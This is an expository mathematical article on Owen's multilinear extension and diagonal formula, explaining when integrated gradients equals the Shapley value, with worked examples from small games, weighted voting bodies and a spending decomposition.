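# Owen's diagonal formula and when integrated gradients equals the Shapley value

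## Shapley values and integrated gradients on the same pair of inputs

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for explaining neural networks. It takes the difference between a network's outputs for an input x and a reference input x', and calculates how much of that difference each input feature, such as a pixel of an image or a word of a sentence, accounts for. The Shapley value can divide the same difference by treating the features as players.

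In 1972 Guillermo Owen showed that the Shapley values of a game are the integral of a gradient along the main diagonal of a cube. IG also integrates a gradient along that diagonal, but it is the gradient of a different function, so IG does not in general compute Shapley values.

Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953, and Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, defined for every game the function on the cube that yields the diagonal formula. Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, began to extend the value to games with infinitely many players, none of whom has any special significance, and published a book on these games in 1974. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, identified the functions for which the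 discrete and continuous methods give the same attributions for every pair of inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and noted that it corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley cost-sharing method.

The name Owen refers to two people in this literature. Art B. Owen is a statistician who has used Shapley values to divide the variance of a function's output among its inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, set that work aside because it measures importance across a whole data set and not for one prediction. The "Owen value" comes from Guillermo Owen, but it is the counterpart of the Shapley value for games whose players have already formed blocs. Giménez and Puente, in *A New Procedure to Calculate the Owen Value*, compute it from the multilinear extension, and *The multilinear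 extension and the coalition structure value* (1993) adapts the diagonal integral to games of this kind.

### The feature-subset game

The network F takes n input features and outputs one number, such as the score of a single class. The input to explain is x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and the baseline x' is a reference input whose feature values stand for "feature absent". Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the baseline for image networks and all-zero embeddings for text. An embedding is the vector of numbers that represents a word inside the network.

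These two inputs define a game in which the features are the players. For any subset S of the features, let v(S) be the output of F when the features in S take their values from x and the rest take theirs from x'. Then v(∅) = F(x') and v(N) = F(x), where N is the set of all features.

Sundararajan and Najmi give an example small enough to do by hand. Let F(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)³, with the input x = (5, 1) and the baseline x' = (0, 0). The game has four values: v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 5³ = 125, v({2}) = 1³ = 1 and v({1, 2}) = 6³ = 216, which is the total to divide between the two features.

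To compute Shapley values, we start from the baseline and add the features one at a time. Adding feature i to a subset S changes the output by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the feature's marginal contribution. This contribution depends on which features are already in S, so the Shapley value averages it over all n! orders.

| Order | Contribution of feature 1 | Contribution of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 125 − 0 = 125 | 216 − 125 = 91 |
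| 2, then 1 | 216 − 1 = 215 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Average | 170 | 46 |

The averages add up to 216, which is v(N) − v(∅), and they add up to this difference in every game. Within one order, each contribution starts from the value where the previous one ended, so the intermediate values cancel and only v(N) − v(∅) remains. This total is the same for every order, so averaging over orders doesn't change it.

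Many orders give feature i the same marginal contribution, since all that matters is which features came before it. Suppose S has s members. There are s! ways to arrange them ahead of i and (n − s − 1)! ways to arrange the remaining features behind it. Collecting the orders accordingly gives the subset formula for the Shapley value φᵢ:

φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], where the sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i.

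With two features, both weights are 1/2, and the formula gives the averages in the table. For any n, the weights of all subsets of a given size sum to 1/n, so the empty set alone has as much weight as all the subsets of any other size combined.

All of this assumes that an absent feature takes its baseline value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes two common alternatives. One averages the output over replacement values drawn from a reference distribution. The other takes a conditional expectation, averaging the output over the data given that the features in S have the same values as in x. The two alternatives agree only when the features are statistically independent.

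The conditional version is a different game from v, and its Shapley values can differ a great deal. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with the function F(a, b) = b², which does not depend on a. Nearly all of their data has (a, b) equal to (1, 1) or (1, 2), and the input to explain is a very rare point, (5, 5). In the baseline game, a gets exactly zero. In the conditional game, fixing a = 5 leaves only data with b = 5, which raises the expected output from about 2.5 to 25, and a gets half of that rise, 11.25. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) originally used the conditional game, so a gap between IG and a SHAP value may come from the choice of game rather than from integrating along the diagonal.

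### Integrated gradients

The partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ measures how fast the output changes when feature i alone changes. Multiplying this derivative at x by the change in the feature, xᵢ − x'ᵢ, gives a simple attribution, but the attributions may not sum to the change in output. In the example, both partial derivatives equal 3(x₁ + x₂)², which is 108 at the input, so the attributions are 540 and 108. They total 648, but the output changes by only 216. The attributions can also be too small. If the output has levelled off at x, the gradient there is zero, so the attributions are zero even if the output changed a lot between x' and x.

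IG averages the derivative over the whole straight line from x' to x instead:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(x' + t(x − x')) dt.

The line in the example consists of the points (5t, t). The derivative there is 3(6t)² = 108t², whose average for t between 0 and 1 is 36. Feature 1 therefore gets 5 · 36 = 180 and feature 2 gets 1 · 36 = 36.

These also add up to 216, and the chain rule explains why. Let h(t) = F(x' + t(x − x')) be the output along the line. Its derivative is

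dh/dt = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · (∂F/∂xᵢ)(x' + t(x − x')).

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0) = F(x) − F(x') on the left and the sum of the IGᵢ on the right.

The argument requires F to be smooth enough along the line from x' to x. Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a continuous F whose partial derivatives are discontinuous only on a set of measure zero, a condition they note is met by networks with sigmoids, pooling and ReLUs (units that compute max(0, u)). This condition is slightly too weak, because a set of measure zero in the whole space can still contain the entire line. The sum property does hold if the line crosses these discontinuities at only finitely many points. In practice, one approximates the integral with a sum, usually over 20 to 300 steps, and uses the sum property as a check, taking more steps if the attributions do not add up to F(x) − F(x').

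The Shapley value divides the 216 into 170 and 46, and IG divides it into 180 and 36. Sundararajan and Najmi find the IG split a bit more principled, because F depends only on x₁ + x₂ and IG divides the credit in proportion to the inputs, 5 to 1. They prefer one property over others, which does not make the Shapley split a mistake.

### Both methods on the unit cube

A change of coordinates makes the two easier to compare. The unit cube consists of the points z = (z₁, …, zₙ) with every zᵢ between 0 and 1. Define the interpolated network g on it by

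g(z) = F(x'₁ + z₁(x₁ − x'₁), …, x'ₙ + zₙ(xₙ − x'ₙ)).

Each zᵢ works as a dial for one feature, with the baseline value at 0 and the input value at 1. A corner of the cube has every dial at one end or the other, so it corresponds to a subset S of features, and the value of g there is v(S). The straight line from x' to x becomes the main diagonal, the set of points (t, t, …, t). By the chain rule ∂g/∂zᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ, which absorbs the factor in front of the integral:

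IGᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂g/∂zᵢ)(t, t, …, t) dt.

The Shapley values depend only on the values of g at the 2ⁿ corners of the cube, while IG depends only on the gradient of g along the diagonal. The diagonal meets only two corners, (0, …, 0) and (1, …, 1). The values of g there determine the total that both methods distribute, F(x) − F(x'), but not how it is divided. Changing g near the middle of the cube but not at the corners can therefore change IG without changing any Shapley value, and changing g only near a corner off the diagonal changes the Shapley values but not IG.

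The Shapley and Aumann–Shapley values integrate the same gradient along different paths through the cube. Along an edge, one zᵢ goes from 0 to 1 while the other coordinates stay fixed, and the integral of ∂g/∂zᵢ is a marginal contribution. Each order of the features therefore gives a path along n edges. Sun and Sundararajan define the Shapley value, which they call Shapley–Shubik, as the average over all n! of these paths, and the Aumann–Shapley value as the integral along the cube's main diagonal.

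The network receives quite different inputs along these routes. With a black baseline, the diagonal passes through dimmed copies of the image, whereas most corners are images with some pixels blacked out, which may not resemble anything in the training data. A 100 × 100 image with one feature per pixel has 2^10,000 corners, and even a single order of the features takes about 10,000 calls to the network.

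For text, we treat each whole token (a word or word piece) as one feature, although the network receives it as a vector with many coordinates. The game v(S) swaps whole tokens, so the dial zᵢ must move all the coordinates of token i together. By the chain rule, ∂g/∂zᵢ is a sum over those coordinates, so the IG of a token is the sum of the IG values of its embedding coordinates.

### Multilinear and additively separable functions

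How g behaves between the corners determines whether the Shapley values, computed from the corners, equal the integrated gradients, computed along the diagonal. A function is multilinear if it is linear, with a constant allowed, in each variable when the others stay fixed, so no variable has a power above one. For example, 2 + 3z₁ − z₂ + 4z₁z₂ is multilinear, but z₁² is not. A multilinear function need not be linear in all its variables at once, since z₁z₂ equals t² along the diagonal.

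A function is additively separable if it is a sum of functions of one variable each. Its variables do not interact, even if those functions are nonlinear. For example, z₁² + exp(z₂) is additively separable, but z₁z₂ is not.

When each feature is a single number, the step from F to g preserves both properties, because it only shifts and rescales each variable. This can fail when each feature is a token, because a single variable zᵢ moves all of the token's embedding coordinates. Suppose F multiplies two embedding coordinates of the same token and the baseline is zero. F is multilinear in the coordinates, but g contains zᵢ², so g is not multilinear. For text, the properties therefore have to be checked on g.

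The cube from the example expands to x₁³ + 3x₁²x₂ + 3x₁x₂² + x₂³. Because of its two middle terms, it is not multilinear, additively separable, or a sum of one function of each kind.

For any game v, exactly one multilinear function on the cube equals v at every corner. Owen called this function the multilinear extension, written M here. In the example, M(z) = 125z₁ + z₂ + 90z₁z₂, while g(z) = (5z₁ + z₂)³. The two functions match at all four corners, but at the centre of the square g is 27 and M is 85.5. Owen proved that the integral of ∂M/∂zᵢ along the main diagonal is the Shapley value of feature i. IG is the same integral with g in place of M. The two methods therefore agree on feature i exactly when ∂g/∂zᵢ and ∂M/∂zᵢ have the same integral along the diagonal.

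## Owen's formula worked out on a game with three features

Owen's formula turns the Shapley value, a weighted sum over subsets, into an integral over a single variable. A game with three features is large enough to show every step, and the table gives its eight values.

| Features present | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 10 |

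Feature 1 is worth 2 alone. Features 2 and 3 are each worth 0 alone but 3 together. Features 1 and 2 together are worth 6, which is 4 more than the sum of their separate values. All three features together are worth 10, which is the total to divide among them.

### From eight values to a function on the cube

For any game v, the multilinear extension is

M(z) = Σ v(S) · ∏ zᵢ · ∏ (1 − zⱼ),

where the sum runs over all subsets S, the first product over the features i in S, and the second over the features j outside S. Each variable occurs exactly once in every term, so M is multilinear. To see that M equals v at the corners, take the corner of a subset T, where zᵢ = 1 for the features in T and zᵢ = 0 for the others. The term for S = T has only ones in its products and contributes v(T). For any other S, some feature belongs to one of the two subsets and not to the other, and it puts a zero into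 the product. Only v(T) remains.

In the example three of the eight values are zero, which leaves five terms:

M(z) = 2z₁(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃) + 6z₁z₂(1 − z₃) + 2z₁(1 − z₂)z₃ + 3(1 − z₁)z₂z₃ + 10z₁z₂z₃.

Multiplying out gives

M(z) = 2z₁ + 4z₁z₂ + 3z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃.

The z₁z₃ term vanishes because the −2 from the first product cancels the +2 from the third. This fits the table, where adding feature 3 to feature 1 does not change the value.

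We can also read the coefficients straight from the game. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, use the Möbius transform for this, an alternating sum over the subsets of T:

a(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) · v(R), where R runs over all subsets of T and |T| is the number of features in T.

For T = {1, 2}, the sum is 6 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 4. For all three features, it is 10 − 6 − 2 − 3 + 2 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 1. So a(T) is the part of the output that appears only when every feature in T is present.

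No other multilinear function equals v at every corner. If two did, their difference D would also be multilinear, and it would be zero at every corner. Only one variable changes along an edge of the cube, so D is linear there, and because it is zero at both ends, it is zero on the whole edge. A line across a square face, parallel to one of its sides, runs between two opposite edges. D is linear along that line too and zero at both ends, so it is zero on the whole face. The same argument applied to lines between opposite faces, parallel to an edge, shows that D is zero inside the cube, so the two functions are the same. With more than three features, the argument repeats one dimension at a time.

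Suppose we include each feature i with probability zᵢ, independently of the others. The probability of getting exactly the subset S is then the pair of products in the formula for M, so M(z) is the expected value of v. At the centre of the cube every subset is equally likely, so M(½, ½, ½) = 2.875 is the plain average of the eight values in the table.

### The derivative as an average marginal contribution

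Since M is linear in zᵢ, its slope in that direction stays the same all the way from zᵢ = 0 to zᵢ = 1. The slope therefore equals the total change between the two ends:

∂M/∂zᵢ = M(z with zᵢ = 1) − M(z with zᵢ = 0).

The first term is the expected output when feature i is present and the other features are present at random. The second is the same expectation with feature i absent. We can draw the same random subset S of the other features for both terms, so their difference, the partial derivative, is the expected value of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This is feature i's expected marginal contribution to a random subset of the others.

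For feature 1 in the example, ∂M/∂z₁ = 2 + 4z₂ + z₂z₃. On the main diagonal, features 2 and 3 are each present with probability t, and there are four cases: neither is present, only feature 2 is, only feature 3 is, or both are.

| Others present | Probability | Contribution of feature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1 − t)² | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| 2 | t(1 − t) | 6 − 0 = 6 |
| 3 | t(1 − t) | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| 2, 3 | t² | 10 − 3 = 7 |

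The expected contribution is 2(1 − t)² + 8t(1 − t) + 7t², which simplifies to 2 + 4t + t². Setting z₂ = z₃ = t in the derivative gives the same polynomial. For n features, Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, write the general version as

(∂M/∂zᵢ)(t, …, t) = Σ t^s (1 − t)^(n−1−s) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs over the subsets without feature i and s is the number of features in S.

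The interpolated network g need not have these properties. If g curves as zᵢ goes from 0 to 1, its slope at one point can differ from its change between the two ends, and then ∂g/∂zᵢ is not an average of marginal contributions. Owen's formula is a theorem about M, and both proofs below start from the fact that M's derivative is an expected marginal contribution.

### A proof by integrating the weights

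In symbols, Owen's formula is

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂M/∂zᵢ)(t, t, …, t) dt.

*DU-Shapley* (2023), a paper on pricing data sets, locates it as Theorem 5 of Owen's 1972 article. The direct proof integrates the sum above term by term. The marginal contributions do not depend on t, so only the factors t^s (1 − t)^(n−1−s) need integrating, and the formula holds if each integral equals the Shapley weight of its subset:

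∫₀¹ t^s (1 − t)^(n−1−s) dt = s!(n − s − 1)!/n!.

This is a value of the beta function. Integration by parts proves it. The boundary terms vanish, because t^s is zero at one end and the power of 1 − t is zero at the other, and what remains is

∫₀¹ t^s (1 − t)^(n−1−s) dt = [s/(n − s)] · ∫₀¹ t^(s−1) (1 − t)^(n−s) dt.

Each step lowers the power of t by one, raises the power of 1 − t by one and multiplies the integral by a fraction. After s steps the factor of t is gone, and the remaining integral, ∫₀¹ (1 − t)^(n−1) dt, equals 1/n. The numerators of the fractions multiply to s!. The denominators run from n − s to n − 1, and together with the final n they multiply to n!/(n − s − 1)!. Dividing s! by this product gives the Shapley weight, s!(n − s − 1)!/n!.

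With three features the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for a pair. Feature 1 therefore gets 2/3 + 6/6 + 2/6 + 7/3 = 13/3. Using the polynomials directly is quicker:

- φ₁ = ∫₀¹ (2 + 4t + t²) dt = 13/3
- φ₂ = ∫₀¹ (7t + t²) dt = 23/6
- φ₃ = ∫₀¹ (3t + t²) dt = 11/6

These add up to 10, as they should.

The terms of M give a shortcut. Along the diagonal, the derivative of a product of k variables with respect to any one of them is t^(k−1), which integrates to 1/k from 0 to 1. Each term's coefficient is therefore split equally among its features. Feature 1 gets all of the 2 from 2z₁, half of the 4 from 4z₁z₂ and a third of the 1 from z₁z₂z₃, which again makes 13/3. Casajus and Huettner (2017) prove a more general version of Owen's formula this way in *Resolution of Solutions and the Multilinear Extension of Cooperative Games*. Both sides of the formula are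 linear in v, so it is enough to check games whose extension is a single product.

### A proof by random arrival times

The other proof uses random arrival times instead of integration by parts. Each feature's arrival time is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Ties have probability zero, and all n! orders of arrival are equally likely because the times are independent and identically distributed. The Shapley value of feature i is therefore its expected marginal contribution when it arrives.

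Suppose feature i arrives at time t. Each other feature has already arrived with probability t, since its arrival time is uniform, and these events are independent. The features already present therefore form the random subset from the previous table. The expected marginal contribution of feature i to this subset is ∂M/∂zᵢ at the point (t, …, t). The arrival time of i is also uniform, so averaging over it means integrating this derivative over t from 0 to 1, which gives Owen's formula.

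We can check the three values against the six orders.

| Order | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Sum | 26 | 23 | 11 |

Dividing the sums by six gives 13/3, 23/6 and 11/6.

A feature that arrives at time t joins few or no others when t is near 0 and nearly all of them when t is near 1. In the example, feature 2 adds nothing at t = 0, when no other feature is present, and 8 at t = 1, when features 1 and 3 are both present. Its Shapley value, 23/6, is the average of its expected contribution over all t from 0 to 1.

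### Other averages and other paths

The integral gives every t the same weight. If we instead take the gradient of M only at the midpoint of the cube, t = ½, we get the Banzhaf value, as *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value* (Owen, 1975) showed. The Banzhaf value averages a player's marginal contribution over all subsets of the other players, with equal weight on each subset. For feature 1, this average is (2 + 6 + 2 + 7)/4 = 4.25, which matches the derivative at the midpoint, 2 + 4 · ½ + ¼ = 4.25.

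In a game this small the Banzhaf value is close to the Shapley value, but the two weight subsets very differently when there are many features. With 101 features, about 96 percent of the Banzhaf draws include between 40 and 60 of the other 100. The Shapley value gives each subset size from 0 to 100 the same total weight, so sizes 40 to 60 receive only about 21 percent. A feature that matters mainly when almost none or almost all of the others are present can therefore have a large Shapley value and a tiny Banzhaf value.

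The Banzhaf values of the three features add up to 9.75, not 10. Along the diagonal, the three derivatives add up to 2 + 14t + 3t², the rate of change of M(t, t, t). Its integral from t = 0 to t = 1 is 10, but its value at the midpoint, t = 1/2, is 9.75.

Any probability density on the diagonal defines an average of the marginal contributions. For three features, the partial derivatives along the diagonal are polynomials of degree at most two, so any density with mean ½ and mean square ⅓ gives the Shapley value exactly. A weighted average of the derivatives at a few well-chosen points can also replace the integral. Only the uniform density gives the Shapley value for games of every size.

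Casajus and Huettner study the density −ln t, which puts most of its weight near the start of the diagonal. This density gives a feature's direct contribution, and the Shapley value is the sum of that contribution and the feature's effect on the direct contributions of the others. Under −ln t, a product of k variables gives each of its features 1/k² instead of 1/k, so feature 1 has a direct contribution of 2 + 4/4 + 1/9 = 28/9. If feature 1 leaves the game, the direct contributions of features 2 and 3 fall to 3/4 each, a total loss of 11/9. Adding this loss to 28/9 gives 39/9 = 13/3, the Shapley value of feature 1.

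The three direct contributions sum to 35/6, which is the potential of the game. Casajus and Huettner define the potential so that a player's Shapley value equals the drop in potential when that player leaves. Without feature 1, the only term left in M is 3z₂z₃, whose potential is 3/2, so feature 1's Shapley value is again 35/6 − 3/2 = 13/3.

Instead of reweighting the points of the diagonal, we can change the path. Let the path be zᵢ = t^(wᵢ), with a positive weight wᵢ for each feature, and integrate the gradient along it:

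φᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂M/∂zᵢ)(t^(w₁), …, t^(wₙ)) · wᵢ t^(wᵢ−1) dt.

The last factor is the speed at which zᵢ moves. With equal weights the path is the diagonal, and the common weight does not matter because the integral does not depend on how fast the path is followed. With unequal weights the path curves, and the result is the weighted Shapley value. Kalai and Samet applied Owen's technique to this value in 1988, according to a review of *The multilinear extension and the coalition structure value*. The weighted value divides each coefficient of M among the features in its term, in proportion to their weights. If feature 1 has weight 2 and the others have weight 1, feature 1 receives two thirds of the 4 in 4z₁z₂ and half of the 1 in z₁z₂z₃, for a total of 2 + 8/3 + 1/2 = 31/6.

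The probability that feature 1 has arrived by time t is now t², so it tends to arrive late. This explains the gain, because in this game a late arrival raises a feature's expected credit from the extra terms in M. The feature that completes a product receives the product's whole coefficient.

| Rule applied to M | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, uniform (Shapley) | 4.33 | 3.83 | 1.83 | 10 |
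| Start of the diagonal, t = 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Midpoint (Banzhaf) | 4.25 | 3.75 | 1.75 | 9.75 |
| End of the diagonal, t = 1 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 |
| Diagonal, density −ln t | 3.11 | 1.86 | 0.86 | 5.83 |
| Path (t², t, t) (weighted Shapley) | 5.17 | 3.08 | 1.75 | 10 |

Along the curved path, the shares still add up to 10, because the chain rule applies to every smooth path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). But two features with the same role in the game get different shares if their weights differ. The uniform integral along the diagonal gives such features equal shares and also preserves the total.

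### Large voting games

Owen presented the multilinear extension in 1972 to help compute the values of large games, mainly those that model voting bodies. In a weighted voting game, member i has wᵢ votes, and a proposal passes if it gets at least q votes. We set v(S) = 1 if the members of S together have at least q votes, and v(S) = 0 otherwise. The marginal contribution of member i to a group is then 1 if adding i's votes turns it from a losing group into a winning one, and 0 otherwise. Game theorists call the Shapley value of such a game the Shapley–Shubik index.

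The index can differ sharply from the share of votes. *Computing Power Indices for Large Voting Games* (Leech, 2002) gives the example of a company where motions pass by simple majority and three shareholders hold 49, 49 and 2 percent. Any two can win together, so M = z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₃ − 2z₁z₂z₃. The derivative along the diagonal is 2t − 2t² for each shareholder, and its integral is 1/3, so the smallest shareholder has as much power as either of the others. At the midpoint the derivative is ½ for all three, so their Banzhaf values add up to 1.5.

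Leech estimates that going through all subsets is practical for up to about 30 members. Using the exact extension M is generally no easier, since it can have 2ⁿ terms, and Leech cites a study of voting in the European Community where it was infeasible for 19 members. Owen's approximation avoids writing M out. Along the diagonal, the derivative for member i is the probability that i's votes decide the outcome when every other member votes in favour with probability t. Member i's votes are decisive when the other members cast at least q − wᵢ but fewer than q votes in favour.

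That number is a sum of many independent random quantities, so by the central limit theorem it roughly follows a normal distribution. Its mean is t times the sum of the other members' votes. Its variance is t(1 − t) times the sum of the squares of their votes. The derivative is therefore approximately

Φ((q − μ)/σ) − Φ((q − wᵢ − μ)/σ),

where μ is the mean, σ is the square root of the variance, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function. Integrating this expression numerically over t gives the Shapley–Shubik index, and setting t = ½ gives the Banzhaf value. Once we have the two sums, the work for one member no longer depends on how many members there are.

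The normal approximation is close for the United States electoral college. Matsui and Matsui, in *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games*, report exact indices for a version with 51 players, 538 votes and a quota of 270, in which the largest state has 54 votes. The other states have 484 votes, and the squares of their votes sum to 7,280. At t = ½, the number of votes they cast in favour has a mean of 242 and a standard deviation of about 42.7. The largest state decides the outcome if that number is between 216 and 269. The normal approximation gives this a probability of 0.473, and the exact Banzhaf value is 0.466. Integrating the approximate probability over t gives a Shapley–Shubik index of 0.1084, compared with the exact value of 0.1081.

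Dynamic programming produced the exact figures in a few minutes on a workstation in the late 1990s. It counts subsets by their total votes instead of listing them one by one, which works because electoral votes are small whole numbers. When vote counts can be arbitrarily large, exact computation is #P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest counting problems and no fast general method is known.

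The normal approximation is less reliable when a few members hold a large part of the votes. Leech tested it on the Board of Governors of the International Monetary Fund, which had 178 members. The United States held 17.55 percent of the votes. The error in the Shapley–Shubik index was below 2 percent for every member he reports. The approximate Banzhaf value was 35 percent too high for Japan, the second largest member, and more than 25 percent too high for nearly all the rest.

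This is probably because the other members' votes cluster around two totals, one with the United States in favour and one with it against. At t = ½, the totals at which Japan would decide a simple majority fall in the gap between the clusters, where a single normal curve peaks. Integrating over t moves both clusters past the quota, so errors at one t largely offset errors at another. But in an artificial game of 100 players, two of whom held 29 and nearly 20 percent of the votes, Leech found that the approximate Shapley–Shubik indices for these two were still 5 and 15 percent too high.

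To fix this, he goes through all subsets of the few largest members exactly and uses the normal distribution only for the rest. In the IMF example, treating only the United States exactly brings the error in the Shapley–Shubik index below 0.1 percent for all the other members he lists. The amount of computation doubles with each additional member treated exactly, but grows only linearly with the total number of members.

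Owen also used the extension for games built from smaller games. In a presidential election, the voters of a state decide how its electors vote, and the states then play the electoral college game. If M_k is the extension of the contest in state k, we get the extension of the whole election by substituting M₁, M₂ and so on for the variables in the electoral college's extension. By the chain rule, the derivative for a voter is the state's derivative in the electoral college times the voter's derivative within the state. If each state holds a majority vote among an odd number of voters, every M_k equals ½ at the midpoint, so a voter's Banzhaf value is the state's Banzhaf value in the electoral college times the voter's Banzhaf value within the state.

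The Shapley value has no such product rule. When every voter votes in favour with probability t, the probability that a large state votes in favour rises sharply from near 0 to near 1 around t = ½, and the rise is steeper in larger states. The diagonal of the voters' cube therefore maps to a curved path through the states' cube. In *Evaluation of a Presidential Election Game*, Owen (1975) approximated the Shapley values of this game and used the electoral college game to estimate the likely error. He found a strong bias in favour of the larger states and a small one in favour of the smallest.

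For some games no approximation is necessary, because M has a short formula. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified $O(n^2)$ Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) treats games of the form v(S) = 1 − ∏ (1 − pᵢ), with the product over the members of S. We can think of detectors that each catch a fault independently with probability pᵢ, so that v(S) is the probability that at least one detector in S catches it. To get M we replace every pᵢ by pᵢzᵢ and let the product run over all n detectors, and Owen's formula becomes

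φᵢ = pᵢ ∫₀¹ ∏ (1 − pⱼt) dt, with the product over all j other than i.

Three detectors that catch a fault with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 together catch it 97.5 percent of the time. The formula assigns 52.5 percentage points of this to the first detector and 22.5 to each of the others. The integrand is a polynomial in t of degree n − 1, so we can calculate these values without enumerating the 2ⁿ subsets.

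A neural network's feature-subset game usually has no short formula for M and isn't structured like a vote count. For such games, *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (Okhrati and Lipani, 2020) estimates the integral by drawing random subsets at evenly spaced values of t.

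## A product of features, where the two methods agree

If the interpolated network g is multilinear, integrated gradients equal the Shapley values. M is the only multilinear function that equals v at every corner of the cube. A multilinear g also equals v there, so it must be M, and the integral of its gradient along the diagonal is Owen's integral. When each feature is a single number, a multilinear network F gives a multilinear g for every input and baseline, so the two methods always agree on such a network.

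### Dividing a rise in spending

Sun and Sundararajan give the example of a firm that buys a good abroad. It spends e = a · p · c, where a is the amount it buys, p is the price per unit in the foreign currency and c is the exchange rate. From one quarter to the next, a rises from 4 to 5, p from 1 to 12 and c from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. The manufacturing department determines how much the firm needs, the procurement department negotiates the price, and neither controls the exchange rate. To judge the two departments, the firm has to divide the increase of 86 among the three factors.

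Multiplying each partial derivative at the final values by the change in that factor gives 18 for a, 82.5 for p and 30 for c, which add up to 130.5 rather than 86. The same calculation at the initial values gives 1, 44 and 2, which add up to only 47.

Because e is linear in each factor, the derivative with respect to a factor, times that factor's change, is the exact effect of changing it alone. Derivatives at the final values give each factor's effect if it changes last, and derivatives at the initial values give its effect if it changes first. Summing the effects at the final values counts the factors' joint effects more than once, while summing those at the initial values leaves them out. Derivatives at the midpoint give a total of 84.625, which is closer but still short of 86.

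The corners of the cube give the spending for every combination of old and new values.

| Factors at their new values | none | a | p | c | a, p | a, c | p, c | a, p, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 4 | 5 | 48 | 6 | 60 | 7.5 | 72 | 90 |

Weighting each factor's marginal contributions by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, as in the earlier game with three features, gives the Shapley values:

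- a: 1/3 · 1 + 1/6 · 12 + 1/6 · 1.5 + 1/3 · 18 = 8.58
- p: 1/3 · 44 + 1/6 · 55 + 1/6 · 66 + 1/3 · 82.5 = 62.33
- c: 1/3 · 2 + 1/6 · 24 + 1/6 · 2.5 + 1/3 · 30 = 15.08

For IG, the interpolated function is g(z) = (4 + z₁)(1 + 11z₂)(1 + 0.5z₃). Its partial derivatives along the diagonal are polynomials in t, and integrating them from 0 to 1 gives the same three numbers:

- a: ∫₀¹ (1 + 11.5t + 5.5t²) dt = 8.58
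- p: ∫₀¹ (44 + 33t + 5.5t²) dt = 62.33
- c: ∫₀¹ (2 + 22.5t + 5.5t²) dt = 15.08

Multiplying out g separates the individual effects from the joint ones:

g(z) = 4 + z₁ + 44z₂ + 2z₃ + 11z₁z₂ + 0.5z₁z₃ + 22z₂z₃ + 5.5z₁z₂z₃.

Both methods split each coefficient equally among the features in its term. The price gets 44 for its own effect, half of 11, half of 22 and a third of 5.5, for a total of 62.33.

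With two factors, each factor gets its own change times the average of the other's old and new values. Investment analysts face this case when they compare a portfolio with a benchmark, because the result in each asset class is a rate of return times an amount invested. Their standard method reports the product of the two differences as a separate term, which Sun and Sundararajan say yields no insight. The Shapley value and IG give half of that term to the return and half to the amount.

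### Terms that depend on one feature

Suppose the network also contains a term h(xᵢ) that depends on a single feature. Whatever order the features are added in, adding feature i changes this term by h(xᵢ) − h(x'ᵢ), and adding any other feature leaves it unchanged. The Shapley value therefore assigns the whole change to feature i. IG does too, because integrating the derivative of h from x'ᵢ to xᵢ gives h(xᵢ) − h(x'ᵢ) by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

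The shape of h between the two values doesn't matter as long as the fundamental theorem of calculus applies to it. In *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022; Art B. Owen, not Guillermo) note that h need not be differentiable everywhere and can be any continuous piecewise linear function. If h had a jump, the two methods would disagree because IG would leave out the jump.

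Suppose the firm also pays 2a² for storage. This cost rises from 32 to 50, so both methods add 18 to the attribution of a, which becomes 26.58. The attributions of p and c don't change. But g is no longer multilinear, since it now contains 2(4 + z₁)². M has the straight line 32 + 18z₁ in place of this term. The term minus the line is 2z₁² − 2z₁, whose derivative, 4z₁ − 2, integrates to zero between 0 and 1. So g and M can differ inside the cube and still give the same attributions.

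For both methods, the attributions for a sum of functions are the sums of the attributions for each function. The methods therefore agree whenever F is the sum of a multilinear function and an additively separable one, which is Theorem 4.1 of Sun and Sundararajan. They also prove that a smooth F must have this form if the methods agree for every input and baseline.

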